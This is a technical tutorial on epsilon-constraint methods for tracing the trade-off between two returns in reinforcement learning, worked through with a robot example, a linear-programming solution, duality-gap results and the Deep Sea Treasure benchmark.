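# Epsilon-constraint methods for tracing the trade-off between two objectives in reinforcement learning

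## The problem: maximise one return while keeping another above a level

The epsilon-constraint method is a technique from mathematical optimisation for problems with two or more conflicting objectives. It maximises one objective while requiring each of the others to reach at least a chosen level, written ε. Solving the problem at one level gives one compromise, and solving it at several levels shows how much of the first objective is lost for each further unit of the second. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how to act, the method finds policies for agents that must, for example, be both fast and energy-efficient, or both useful and harmless.

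### Two returns for one robot

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so one compares policies by their expected return.

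Take a wheeled robot that carries parcels. Its owner wants it to be quick and also to spare the battery, so the reward needs two components: r1, the distance covered in a step, and r2, minus the energy drawn. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, set out the general form, a Markov decision process whose reward is a vector with one entry per objective. Each policy π then has two expected returns:

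J1(π) = E[Σ γ^t r1,t] and J2(π) = E[Σ γ^t r2,t]

A cost such as energy enters as a negative return. To keep the numbers positive, give the robot a fixed energy allowance and let J2 be the part it leaves unspent. This adds the same constant to every policy's J2 and changes no comparison. Suppose the robot has just four policies, with these values of (J1, J2):

- sprint: (10, 1)
- brisk: (8, 5)
- brisk with the headlights on: (8, 3)
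- crawl: (3, 9)

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both returns and better on one. Brisk dominates brisk with headlights. Sprint, brisk and crawl do not dominate each other, and their return pairs make up the Pareto front (or frontier), the set of pairs that no policy dominates. A policy is weakly Pareto optimal if no other policy beats it on both returns. Brisk with headlights is weakly Pareto optimal because brisk only equals its speed.

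### The constrained problem and its cost form

The epsilon-constraint problem is

maximise J1(π) over all policies π, subject to J2(π) ≥ ε.

At ε = 4 the sprint and the headlights policy both fall short, and brisk is the better of the two that remain.

Work on safe reinforcement learning usually requires an expected cost C to stay at or below a limit d. This is the same problem with J2 = −C and ε = −d. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents in Craftax, a survival video game, to score points while committing few violations such as killing harmless animals. Their cost is the number of violations in an episode (one complete run of the game). They repeated the training with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, which correspond to ε = −0.5, −1, −2 and −4.

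Because J2 is an expectation, the constraint limits the average over many runs, and any single run can still break it. An agent with two violations in every other episode and none in the rest averages one per episode and so meets a limit of 1. Singh and colleagues compared agents with about the same average score, using a budget of one violation per episode. In the worst tenth of episodes, agents trained under the expected-cost constraint averaged 1.14 violations, agents with a fixed penalty per violation averaged 2.20, and agents whose training objective scored each episode on its own averaged 1.04. The methods were indistinguishable on a plot of average score against average violations, which is the kind of plot an epsilon-constraint sweep produces.

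### Where the method comes from

Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, credits the method to Haimes, Lasdon and Wismer. The two criteria in their *On a Bicriterion Formulation of the Problems of Integrated System Identification* (1971) are identifying a system (fitting a model to it) and optimising it. Much of the later literature uses minimisation and upper bounds, but Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, use maximisation and lower bounds, as above.

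The same idea appears in sequential decision-making as the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a Markov decision process with bounds on one or more extra expected returns. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave a unified treatment of the model, in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. This is the epsilon-constraint problem at one fixed level. Engineers who set up a CMDP often have a particular limit in mind and little interest in the rest of the frontier, which may be why the two literatures developed separately.

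Adding a constraint can change what an optimal policy looks like. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that, in processes that can settle into separate groups of states, constraints on expected state-action frequencies may leave a single optimal policy that violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the principle that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. A constraint on an average links branches of the future that one could otherwise plan separately, since saving energy in one branch allows more speed in another. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which also uses lower bounds, therefore allows policies to be random and to depend on the whole history. Without constraints, neither is necessary, because some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state.

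### The sweep, step by step

Tracing the frontier requires a range of levels to try for J2. Maximising J1 alone gives the lowest useful level, and maximising J2 alone gives the highest. The robot's results are (10, 1) and (3, 9), so its useful levels run from 1 to 9. Miettinen calls the table of such results a payoff table and warns that it can give the wrong range for the front. With only two objectives, this error comes from ties. If several policies share the highest J1, the one with the highest J2 gives the correct lower limit, because it dominates every policy with a lower J2.

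Next come the levels themselves, usually at even spacing. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, use the method to steer simulated cars out of emergencies. They divide an estimated range from a to b into d equal parts and place levels at a + (r/d)(b − a) for r = 1, …, d. They solve one constrained problem per level, skip the levels that have no solution, and remove from the collected results every one that another result dominates. For the robot, with levels two apart and one extra level on each side of the range, the sweep goes like this:

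| Level ε | Policies that qualify | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all four | sprint (10, 1) |
| 1 | all four | sprint (10, 1) |
| 3 | brisk, headlights, crawl | (8, 5) or (8, 3) |
| 5 | brisk, crawl | brisk (8, 5) |
| 7 | crawl | crawl (3, 9) |
| 9 | crawl | crawl (3, 9) |
| 10 | none | no solution |

At level 0 the constraint has no effect because the fastest policy already satisfies it, so solving the problem repeats a result from the first step. At level 10 no policy satisfies the constraint, so the problem has no solution. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) count such infeasible levels among the method's serious drawbacks in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, a study of the automatic design of structures. But with two objectives, if one level is infeasible, so is every higher one. GAMS's *The eps-Constraint Method*, an example program for optimisation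 software, uses this to skip the more demanding levels after a failure.

A linear programming solver can prove that a problem has no solution, but a reinforcement learning run ends with some policy even if no policy can reach ε. One has to measure J2 to learn whether the policy reaches ε. If it falls short, ε may still be achievable, because longer or better training might have reached it.

Solves also take time. Wu and Lyu needed 0.15 seconds for one ordinary control problem in their highway scenario, and 44.8 seconds for the 75 solves of a sweep with three objectives and five levels each. With two objectives, the number of solves grows only in proportion to the number of levels, and ten solves took them 2.67 seconds. In reinforcement learning, each solve is a training run. One run in the Craftax study took about three hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a poorly chosen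 level can waste hours of computation.

Spacing the levels evenly along J2 wastes some of them and does not guarantee even spacing in J1. Where a small rise in ε greatly reduces J1, neighbouring levels produce points that are far apart on the frontier. De Weer and colleagues found both clusters and gaps in the frontiers they computed this way, depending on the frontier's shape. Some algorithms therefore use the results so far to choose each new level.

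### What a solve guarantees, and the trouble with ties

Miettinen proves that every solution of the epsilon-constraint problem is weakly Pareto optimal. If another policy beat the solution on both returns, its J2 would be above ε, so it would satisfy the constraint, and its higher J1 would make it the better answer. The method is attractive because it can also reach every point of the frontier, whatever the frontier's shape. When ε equals the J2 of a Pareto optimal policy, any policy that met the constraint with a higher J1 would dominate the Pareto optimal one. This is impossible, so the Pareto optimal policy solves the problem at that ε.

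Both proofs assume that the solver finds the true maximum, but training a neural network does not guarantee this. De Weer and colleagues show that in structural design, where solvers also stop at local optima, these optima can form local fronts, with parts of one front dominating parts of another. A sweep can then return a smooth-looking curve, some of which lies below the real frontier.

Even a perfect solver can return a policy that is only weakly Pareto optimal. If the robot's level is ε = 2, the sprint misses the level and the crawl has a lower J1 than the two brisk policies. Those two have returns (8, 5) and (8, 3), so they tie at J1 = 8 and both solve the problem. The objective contains only J1, so saving energy beyond the level doesn't improve it, and the solver may return (8, 3) even though (8, 5) is better. Miettinen also shows that a unique solution is always Pareto optimal, so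 this can happen only when solutions tie.

How often ties occur depends on the problem. De Weer and colleagues found no points that were only weakly optimal in any of their examples. Wu and Lyu collected some dominated candidates and traced some of these to objectives that take only a few discrete values, in their case the share of ten sampled trajectories that end in a collision. Removing dominated results at the end of the sweep doesn't reliably solve the problem. For example, it removes (8, 3) only if another level happened to produce (8, 5).

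One way to fix this is to solve a second problem that maximises J2 subject to J1 ≥ 8, the best J1 found in the first solve. The solution is (8, 5), which still meets the level because its J2 is at least that of the first solution. This doubles the number of solves. In reinforcement learning, the constraint on J1 also needs a small tolerance, since both returns are estimates and a strict requirement might exclude every policy the learner can find.

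The other repair adds a small bonus for J2 and needs no extra solve. The GAMS program maximises, in the present notation,

J1 + δ (J2 − ε) / R,

where R is the width of J2's range in the payoff table and δ is 0.001. (For the payoff table itself the program uses repeated solves, as in the first repair.) The robot's range has width 8, so at ε = 2 brisk scores 8.000375 and brisk with headlights 8.000125. Any maximiser of this sum is Pareto optimal, because a policy that dominated it would score higher. In exchange, the result may fall short of the best J1, by at most δ as long as ε lies within the range. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) carries the idea over to reinforcement learning, with a CMDP whose reward is built so that only Pareto optimal policies can be optimal. On paper that settles the question. In a training run, a difference of 0.00025 between two policies would probably disappear in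 the noise, and a larger δ buys a visible preference at the price of more J1.

### Weights, prices and the dual update

The main alternative to the epsilon-constraint method is the weighted sum, which maximises J1 + λJ2 for a fixed weight λ ≥ 0 and repeats this for many weights. The weight is the amount of J1 worth giving up for one unit of J2. At λ = 0.4 the robot's best policy is the sprint, with a score of 10.4; at λ = 1 it is brisk, with 13; at λ = 2 it is the crawl, with 21. Any positive weight yields a Pareto optimal policy, so the headlights policy is never chosen, and no weight is infeasible. But depending on the frontier's shape, some of its points may not be optimal at any weight. Weights are also awkward to choose. Miettinen notes that evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced objective values, and Jakob and Blume expect specialists to find a lower bound easier to name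 than a weight, because specialists know the objective's units. Someone who knows the robot must come home with five units of charge may have no idea what λ that implies.

The Lagrangian, J1 + λ(J2 − ε), connects the two methods. The weight λ is now called the Lagrange multiplier and sets the penalty for missing the constraint. For a fixed λ, the term −λε is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian over policies is the same as maximising the weighted sum. If a policy meets the constraint, the added term λ(J2 − ε) is zero or positive, so for every λ ≥ 0 the maximum of the Lagrangian is at least the best constrained value of J1. The new step is to choose the λ that minimises this maximum, which gives the tightest of these upper bounds. Any remaining difference between that bound and the best constrained value is the duality gap. Under smoothness conditions that Miettinen spells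 out, λ at a solution where the constraint binds is the size of the frontier's slope. For example, if λ = 0.7, raising ε slightly lowers the best achievable J1 by about 0.7 units per unit of ε.

In practice the learner adjusts λ while it trains the policy. This is the dual update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(ε − Ĵ2)),

where Ĵ2 is the average second return over recent episodes and η is a step size. With ε = 5, Ĵ2 = 3 and η = 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.2, and the next policy updates give energy more weight. Once Ĵ2 climbs to 6 the multiplier falls by 0.1 a step, never below zero. Singh and colleagues make one such step after each policy update, subtract λ from the game reward for every violation, and cap λ at a maximum. At an infeasible level this scheme would push λ up to its cap and hold it there, which amounts to training with one very large fixed weight. Even at a feasible level policy and price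 respond to each other with a delay, and the pair can oscillate.

### Measuring a computed front

A sweep produces a finite set of return pairs, and researchers compare algorithms by scoring these sets. The most common score is hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For the robot's front, (10, 1), (8, 5) and (3, 9), with (0, 0) as the reference, each pair spans a rectangle and the three together cover 10 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 54. Without brisk, the middle pair, the area drops to 34. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning several objectives from human preferences, describes hypervolume as the only common measure that always gives a higher score to a set that dominates another. Its weakness is that it depends on the choice of reference point. With the reference at (−10, −10), the full front measures 344 and the front without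 brisk 324, so removing brisk reduces the area by 6 per cent instead of 37.

Sparsity measures how far apart neighbouring points lie, and lower is better. In the formula from de las Heras Molins and colleagues, one sorts the returns on each objective, squares the differences between neighbours, adds up the squares and divides by the number of points minus one. The robot's front has a sparsity of (4 + 25 + 16 + 16) / 2 = 30.5. Two nearly identical policies at (8, 5) and (7.9, 5.1) would score 0.02 but give the owner no meaningful choice. *LEMUR* therefore reports sparsity only alongside hypervolume. One of the methods in its comparison always converges to a single policy, for which sparsity is undefined.

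Expected utility measures how well the set would serve a user whose weights are unknown. We draw weights w and 1 − w for the two objectives at random, let the user take the available pair with the highest w J1 + (1 − w) J2, and average the results. With w uniform between 0 and 1, the robot's front scores about 7.72. Removing brisk lowers that only to 7.63, although it lowers the hypervolume by more than a third. Expected utility also ignores frontier points that no weighted sum would select, which particularly disadvantages the epsilon-constraint method. As de las Heras Molins and colleagues point out, it assumes that each weight really leads to the best policy for it. An agent that takes the weights as an input and ignores them can still do well on the standard measures.

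All three measures also ignore the levels, because they use only the return pairs that the policies achieve. If training at ε = 5 ends with a policy worth (9, 4), that pair raises the hypervolume like any other, although its second return is below the required level. Evaluating a front from an epsilon-constraint sweep therefore also requires the shortfall at each level, which is ε − J2 wherever that is positive.

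## A three-action example solved exactly

The parcel robot had only four policies, so checking a short list was enough to find the best one at a given level. Policies that choose actions at random can mix them in any proportion, so there are infinitely many such policies, and they fill in the front between the listed points. An example with one state and three actions shows how this works and can be solved by hand.

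The problem has a single state. At each step the agent picks A, with rewards (1, 0), B, with rewards (0.8, 0.5), or C, with rewards (0, 1). The first number counts towards J1 and the second towards J2. For example, A could represent driving at full speed, B cruising, and C standing still to save the battery. With a discount factor of 0.9, a constant reward r adds up to r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, so the returns are (10, 0) for always choosing A, (8, 5) for B and (0, 10) for C.

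### The constrained problem as a linear program

In a problem with many states, J1 is a complicated function of the action probabilities, because what the agent does in one state affects how often it reaches the others. It becomes simple if one describes a policy by how much time it spends on each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

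with the sum running over all time steps t. This is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Both returns are linear in ρ: J1 is Σ ρ(s, a) r1(s, a) / (1 − γ), and J2 is the same sum with r2.

Not every table of shares is possible, since the agent can only be in a state if it started there or moved there. Write μ(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s | s′, a′) for the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The epsilon-constraint problem is then

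maximise Σ ρ(s, a) r1(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to

- Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) ρ(s′, a′) for every state s,
- Σ ρ(s, a) r2(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≥ ε,
- ρ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

The objective and all the constraints are linear, so standard software can solve this linear program exactly. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* give a version that minimises a cost under a cost limit and omits the factor 1 − γ. A solution ρ gives the policy π(a | s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′). If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits s and any action will do. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that this form is convenient because an optimal policy under constraints may have to be random. However, the program requires the transition probabilities, which a reinforcement learner usually doesn't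 have at the start.

In the example, let a, b and c be the occupancies of the three actions. The only flow equation is a + b + c = 0.1 + 0.9(a + b + c), which simplifies to a + b + c = 1. What remains is

maximise 10a + 8b subject to 5b + 10c ≥ ε, a + b + c = 1 and a, b, c ≥ 0.

For a policy that uses the same probabilities at every step, a, b and c are simply those probabilities.

### The best J1 at every level

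Start with levels between 0 and 5. Action A earns the most J1 but no J2, so the agent has to give some of its time to B or C. Moving one unit of occupancy from A to B costs 2 in J1 and gains 5 in J2, a price of 0.4 per unit. Moving it from A to C costs 10 and gains 10, a price of 1. B is cheaper, so the agent plays it with probability ε/5 and A the rest of the time, which gives

J1 = 10 − 0.4ε for 0 ≤ ε ≤ 5.

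No policy does better, because J1 + 0.4 J2 = 10a + 10b + 4c for every policy, and this is at most 10. Any policy with J2 ≥ ε therefore has J1 ≤ 10 − 0.4ε.

At ε = 5 the agent plays only B, and going further means replacing B with C. Each unit of occupancy moved costs 8 and gains 5, so the price rises to 1.6:

J1 = 8 − 1.6(ε − 5) for 5 ≤ ε ≤ 10.

The same check works with 1.6 in place of 0.4, because J1 + 1.6 J2 = 10a + 16b + 16c, which is at most 16.

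| Level ε | Optimal policy | Best J1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always A | 10 |
| 2.5 | A and B with probability 0.5 each | 9 |
| 5 | always B | 8 |
| 7.5 | B and C with probability 0.5 each | 4 |
| 10 | always C | 0 |

Each step of 2.5 costs 1 unit of J1 in the first half of the range and 4 units in the second.

The test case below uses ε = 7. The agent plays C with probability (7 − 5)/5 = 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, which gives J1 = 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and J2 = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Mixing A and C instead would require playing C with probability 0.7 and give a J1 of only 3.

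### Why the front is concave, and what its slope means

The best J1 is a concave function of ε, falling gently at first and then more steeply as ε rises. This concavity holds in every constrained Markov decision process in which policies may randomise. Suppose a fair coin, tossed at the start of each run, decides whether to follow the best policy for level ε1 or the best policy for level ε2. The resulting occupancy measure is the average of the two policies' measures, so both returns are averages too. The mixed policy therefore satisfies the constraint at the level halfway between ε1 and ε2, and the best J1 at that level is at least the average of the two best values. A biased coin gives the corresponding result at any other level between them.

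Such a policy can be run without the coin toss. The averaged occupancy measure still satisfies the flow equations, so the division above turns it into an ordinary policy that depends only on the current state. With several states, this policy is generally not the average of the two action-probability tables, because in each state it gives more weight to the policy that visits that state more often.

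Concavity also explains the multiplier's value. For a fixed λ, all return pairs with the same value of J1 + λJ2 lie on a straight line, along which J1 falls by λ for each unit increase in J2. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards until it just touches the front. The line's height at J2 = ε is the maximum of the Lagrangian, J1 + λ(J2 − ε), and it can't be below the front. Minimising over λ means tilting the line to make that height as small as possible. Since the front is concave, some line touches it at J2 = ε, and its slope matches the front's there. The multiplier is therefore 0.4 for ε strictly between 0 and 5, and 1.6 for ε strictly between 5 and 10.

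The front has a corner at ε = 5, where lines with every λ from 0.4 to 1.6 touch it, so the multiplier is not unique. Its lowest value is the amount of J1 given up per unit of J2 gained just below the corner, and its highest value is the amount given up per unit gained just above it.

### How much randomness one constraint requires

At ε = 7 the agent randomises between two of the three actions. Even a finite problem with thousands of states needs no more randomness than this if it has a single constraint. With S states, the linear program has S flow equations and one level constraint, so it has S + 1 constraints besides the requirement that occupancies be non-negative. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where at most S + 1 variables are positive. Each state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most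 one extra, so at most one state can have two actions.

*On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same counting argument to a risk-seeking objective, a form of conditional value at risk (CVaR) that averages over the best outcomes. Its program has one more constraint and one more variable that is always positive, so again the policy randomises in at most one state. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that K limits on long-run average costs never require randomising in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of states.

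A policy that randomises in only one state may still do so infinitely often, since the agent can keep returning to that state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* describes policies that avoid this by letting the choice of action depend on time, so that the number of constraints limits the randomisation over a whole run. In the example, the agent can play C for four steps, play C on the fifth step with probability 0.855 and B otherwise, and then play B forever. The first four steps give C 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.3439 of the discounted time, and the fifth adds 0.0561 on average, bringing C's share to the required 0.4. The expected returns are again (4.8, 7), with only one random choice.

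The three ways of reaching that point give different returns on individual runs. If the agent picks B or C at random at the start and keeps to it for the whole run, J2 is 5 in 60 per cent of runs, well below the required level of 7, and 10 in the rest. If the agent randomises at every step, J2 has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of about 0.56. Under the time-dependent plan, J2 is either 6.72 or 7.05. All three have the same expected returns, so they solve the problem at ε = 7 equally well.

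### A sweep of weights and a sweep of levels

A weighted sum J1 + λJ2 gives A a score of 10, B a score of 8 + 5λ and C a score of 10λ. A is best for λ below 0.4, B between 0.4 and 1.6, and C above 1.6. A sweep of 21 weights from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 returns A four times, B eleven times and C four times. The remaining two weights, 0.4 and 1.6, produce ties. At λ = 1.6, B and C both score 16, and so does every mixture of them, including the one that solves the problem at ε = 7. If the solver breaks ties by choosing a single action, it never returns a mixture, and the whole sweep produces only three points.

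The five levels produced five points, and more levels would add more. The hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), is 40 for A, B and C alone, 52.5 for the five points in the table, and 65 for the complete front. Expected utility is the same for all three sets, because no weighted sum of the two objectives is higher for a mixture than for the best single action.

The advantage of the level sweep is smaller here than these hypervolumes suggest, because anyone who has found A, B and C by weights can mix neighbours to obtain the rest of the front without further optimization. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that this holds for two objectives in any finite discounted problem where every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The achievable return pairs then form a convex polygon whose corners belong to deterministic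 policies, and straight lines between neighbouring corners complete the front. With more objectives the polygon becomes a polytope, and the corners alone no longer show which of its faces belong to the front.

They also prove that, for almost all transition probabilities and rewards, neighbouring corners differ in the action they take in just one state. This fits the earlier count, since a mixture of two such neighbours randomises only in that state. Their algorithm uses this property to avoid both sweeps. It solves one weighted problem to find a first corner, evaluates every policy that differs from it in one state, keeps the edges that lie on the front and moves on to the corners at their other ends. Starting from A in the example, it would evaluate B and C, keep the edge from A to B, and then find the edge from B to C. Like the linear program, the algorithm needs a known model. The mixing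 argument fails if the agent has to be deterministic, and weights can then miss much of the front, as the Deep Sea Treasure problem shows.

### Zero duality gap

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that maximising the Lagrangian over policies and then minimising the result over λ gives exactly the best constrained value. Their theorem covers continuous states and actions and any number of constraints. It assumes that rewards are bounded, that the policy may use any probability distribution over actions in each state, and that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious, because the expected return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a duality gap.

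Paternain and colleagues study the best achievable J1 as a function of how far the constraint level is raised, which in the example is the curve derived above. A standard theorem of convex analysis guarantees a zero duality gap if this function is concave and Slater's condition holds. They prove concavity by mixing occupancy measures, as in the coin-toss argument. The problem is hard to analyze in terms of policies but is linear in terms of occupancy measures, and the duality gap depends only on the return pairs that policies can achieve.

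The claim is easy to check at ε = 7. Slater's condition holds because C reaches 10. The Lagrangian is 10 − 7λ for A, 8 − 2λ for B and 3λ for C. A random policy gets a weighted average of these, so the maximum over policies is always the largest of the three. As λ increases, this maximum falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 7.2 at λ = 0.4 and 4.8 at λ = 1.6, then rises. Its minimum, 4.8, equals the constrained optimum. At ε = 10, Slater's condition fails because no policy exceeds 10, but the minimum and the constrained optimum are still equal, both 0, since a finite linear program with an optimal solution never has a gap. However, the optimal multiplier no longer has an upper limit, because every λ from 1.6 upwards attains the minimum.

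From the theorem, Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and constraint levels "trace the same Pareto front". This holds if one collects all the optimal policies at every weight, because the optimal set contains the entire segment from A to B at λ = 0.4 and the entire segment from B to C at λ = 1.6. The weight sweep found only three points because a solver returns only one policy per weight. At λ = 1.6, the mixture with J2 = 7 has the same weighted sum as B, which misses the level by 2, and C, which exceeds it by 3 and earns no J1. The theorem guarantees the value 4.8 but not that a maximiser of the Lagrangian satisfies the constraint. The same tie arises when a learner adjusts λ during training, which is the subject of the monitoring problem.

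Neural networks can't represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose that for every policy the network has some setting whose action probabilities differ from it by at most κ in every state, adding up the absolute differences over actions. Then the minimum over λ of the network's best Lagrangian is at most the true optimum and falls below it by no more than

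(B1 + λκ B2) κ / (1 − γ),

where B1 and B2 bound the sizes of the two rewards and λκ is the multiplier at the slightly higher level ε + B2κ/(1 − γ). In the example both bounds are 1. With κ = 0.01, the higher level is 7.1 and the multiplier there is still 1.6, so the loss is at most 2.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 and the value lies between 4.54 and 4.8. A discount factor of 0.99 would make the factor 1/(1 − γ) ten times as large.

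Paternain and colleagues tested this on a grid with two bridges, where the short route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge that the agent must avoid with 99 per cent probability. The gap effectively vanished when they used a shortest-path algorithm to maximise the Lagrangian exactly at each step. It shrank more slowly when they took a single policy-gradient step instead. Grouping cells, so that the policy had to behave the same way throughout each group, widened the gap, and with very coarse groups the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

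They add that most networks in use are not universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance. This matters for the kind of policy that solves the example at ε = 7. If the action were a continuous speed, and B and C were two different speeds, a bell-shaped distribution could not put 60 per cent of its probability on B and 40 per cent on C without also covering the speeds in between.

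Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) proved that the gap is also zero without discounting, for long-run average rewards in finite problems where some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The usual linear program is not available in that setting and the set of occupancy measures is not convex, so their proof uses other geometric properties of that set.

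### Uncertain transition probabilities reopen the gap

All of this assumes one fixed environment. Engineers often train an agent in a simulator that differs from the real world, and they may want it to meet the constraint under every transition model in some set. The robust version of the problem replaces J1 and J2 with their worst values over that set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of this robust problem with a positive duality gap.

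Their example has two states. Each step in the first state earns 1 unit of the first reward, and each step in the second earns 1 unit of the second reward. From the second state the agent always goes back to the first. In the first state it can stay, or it can try to leave, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5. If the agent tries to leave with probability x, the worst case for J1 is that leaving is easy, and the worst case for J2 is that leaving is hard:

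J1 = 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875x) and J2 = 2x / (8 + x).

The two deterministic policies, always staying and always trying to leave, have worst-case returns (J1, J2) of (2, 0) and about (1.455, 0.222). If the success probability were known, J1 and J2 would always sum to 2, because every step earns one reward or the other, so the front would be a straight line. In the robust problem, the front is J1 = (2 − J2)/(1 + J2), which lies below the straight line between the two deterministic policies.

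Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 at ε = 1, but no policy in their example can reach that level, since the worst-case J2 is at most 2/9. Their formulas do give a gap at reachable levels. At ε = 1/9, the agent has to set x = 8/17, and the best constrained value is 1.7. The Lagrangian bound follows the straight line and gives 19/11, or about 1.727. The gap of about 0.027 is small, but it refutes any general theorem of zero duality gap for the robust problem.

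The earlier proof fails here because no single x reproduces both returns of the coin toss. Following each deterministic policy in half of the runs gives worst-case returns of (19/11, 1/9), a point on the straight line. With a known model, some x would match both returns. Here, matching J1 requires x = 8/19, because leaving is easy in the worst case for J1, and matching J2 requires x = 8/17, because leaving is hard in the worst case for J2. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this obstacle, which is that the worst-case model changes with the policy, so the set of occupancy measures is no longer convex.

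The gap closes again if the agent can toss the coin at the start of each run. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) proves this for policies that draw one deterministic policy at random and then stick to it. The result holds because the robust returns are linear in the drawing probabilities. Ma and colleagues object that this changes the problem, since the classical definition lets the agent randomise at each step. Their objection is fair under that definition, but a user who can accept a random draw at the start gets the better value.

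Even a zero gap would not make the robust problem easy. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, showed that policy-gradient methods can get stuck while optimising the robust Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier, because the gradients of the two returns come from different worst-case models and can cancel out. They proposed an algorithm that follows one gradient at a time and claimed that it always finds a near-optimal policy, but they have since withdrawn this result in an erratum. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, prove that even approximating the optimum is NP-hard, so no general polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. The problem stays NP-hard when the uncertainty about each state and action is independent of the rest.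 This seems hard to reconcile with the polynomial iteration bound that Ganguly and colleagues give for their method.

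## Deep Sea Treasure: choosing constraint levels when weighted sums miss most of the front

In the three-action example, a sweep of weights missed only mixtures, which we can recover by mixing the policies it found. A sweep misses much more when policies cannot randomise. The usual demonstration is Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark that Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2011.

### Ten treasures and two objectives

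A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 cells wide and 11 cells deep. Each step moves it one cell up, down, left or right. Every column has one treasure on the sea floor, and the dive ends when the submarine reaches one. Let J1 be the value of the treasure and J2 be the negative of the number of steps, both without discounting. The epsilon-constraint problem at ε = −k is to find the most treasure within k steps.

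The moves are deterministic. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) proves that every dive that hits the sea floor or runs out of time is dominated by some other dive. That leaves only the shortest route to each treasure, so the front has ten points. The treasure values below are the original ones, as listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

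| Treasure | Fewest steps | Step limits k that return it | Beats the 1 if λ is below | Beats the 124 if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1–2 | – | 6.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 3–4 | 0.50 | 7.63 |
| 3 | 5 | 5–6 | 0.50 | 8.64 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0.67 | 9.92 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 10.55 |
| 16 | 9 | 9–12 | 1.88 | 10.80 |
| 24 | 13 | 13 | 1.92 | 16.67 |
| 50 | 14 | 14–16 | 3.77 | 14.80 |
| 74 | 17 | 17–18 | 4.56 | 25.00 |
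| 124 | 19 | 19 or more | 6.83 | – |

These ten pairs have a hypervolume of 1155 relative to the reference point (0, −25), which is the maximum that *Model-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wiering, Withagen and Drugan, 2014) gives for the benchmark.

### Why weights find only two of them

A weighted sum scores each dive as its treasure minus λ times its steps. A dive to the treasure worth 50 outscores a dive to the 1 only if 50 − 14λ > 1 − λ, so λ must be below 3.77. It outscores a dive to the 124 only if 50 − 14λ > 124 − 19λ, so λ must be above 14.8. No weight satisfies both conditions. The last two columns of the table give the same pair of bounds for the other treasures, and no weight satisfies both bounds for any of the eight in the middle. The best dive is to the 124 when λ is below 6.83 and to the 1 when λ is above it.

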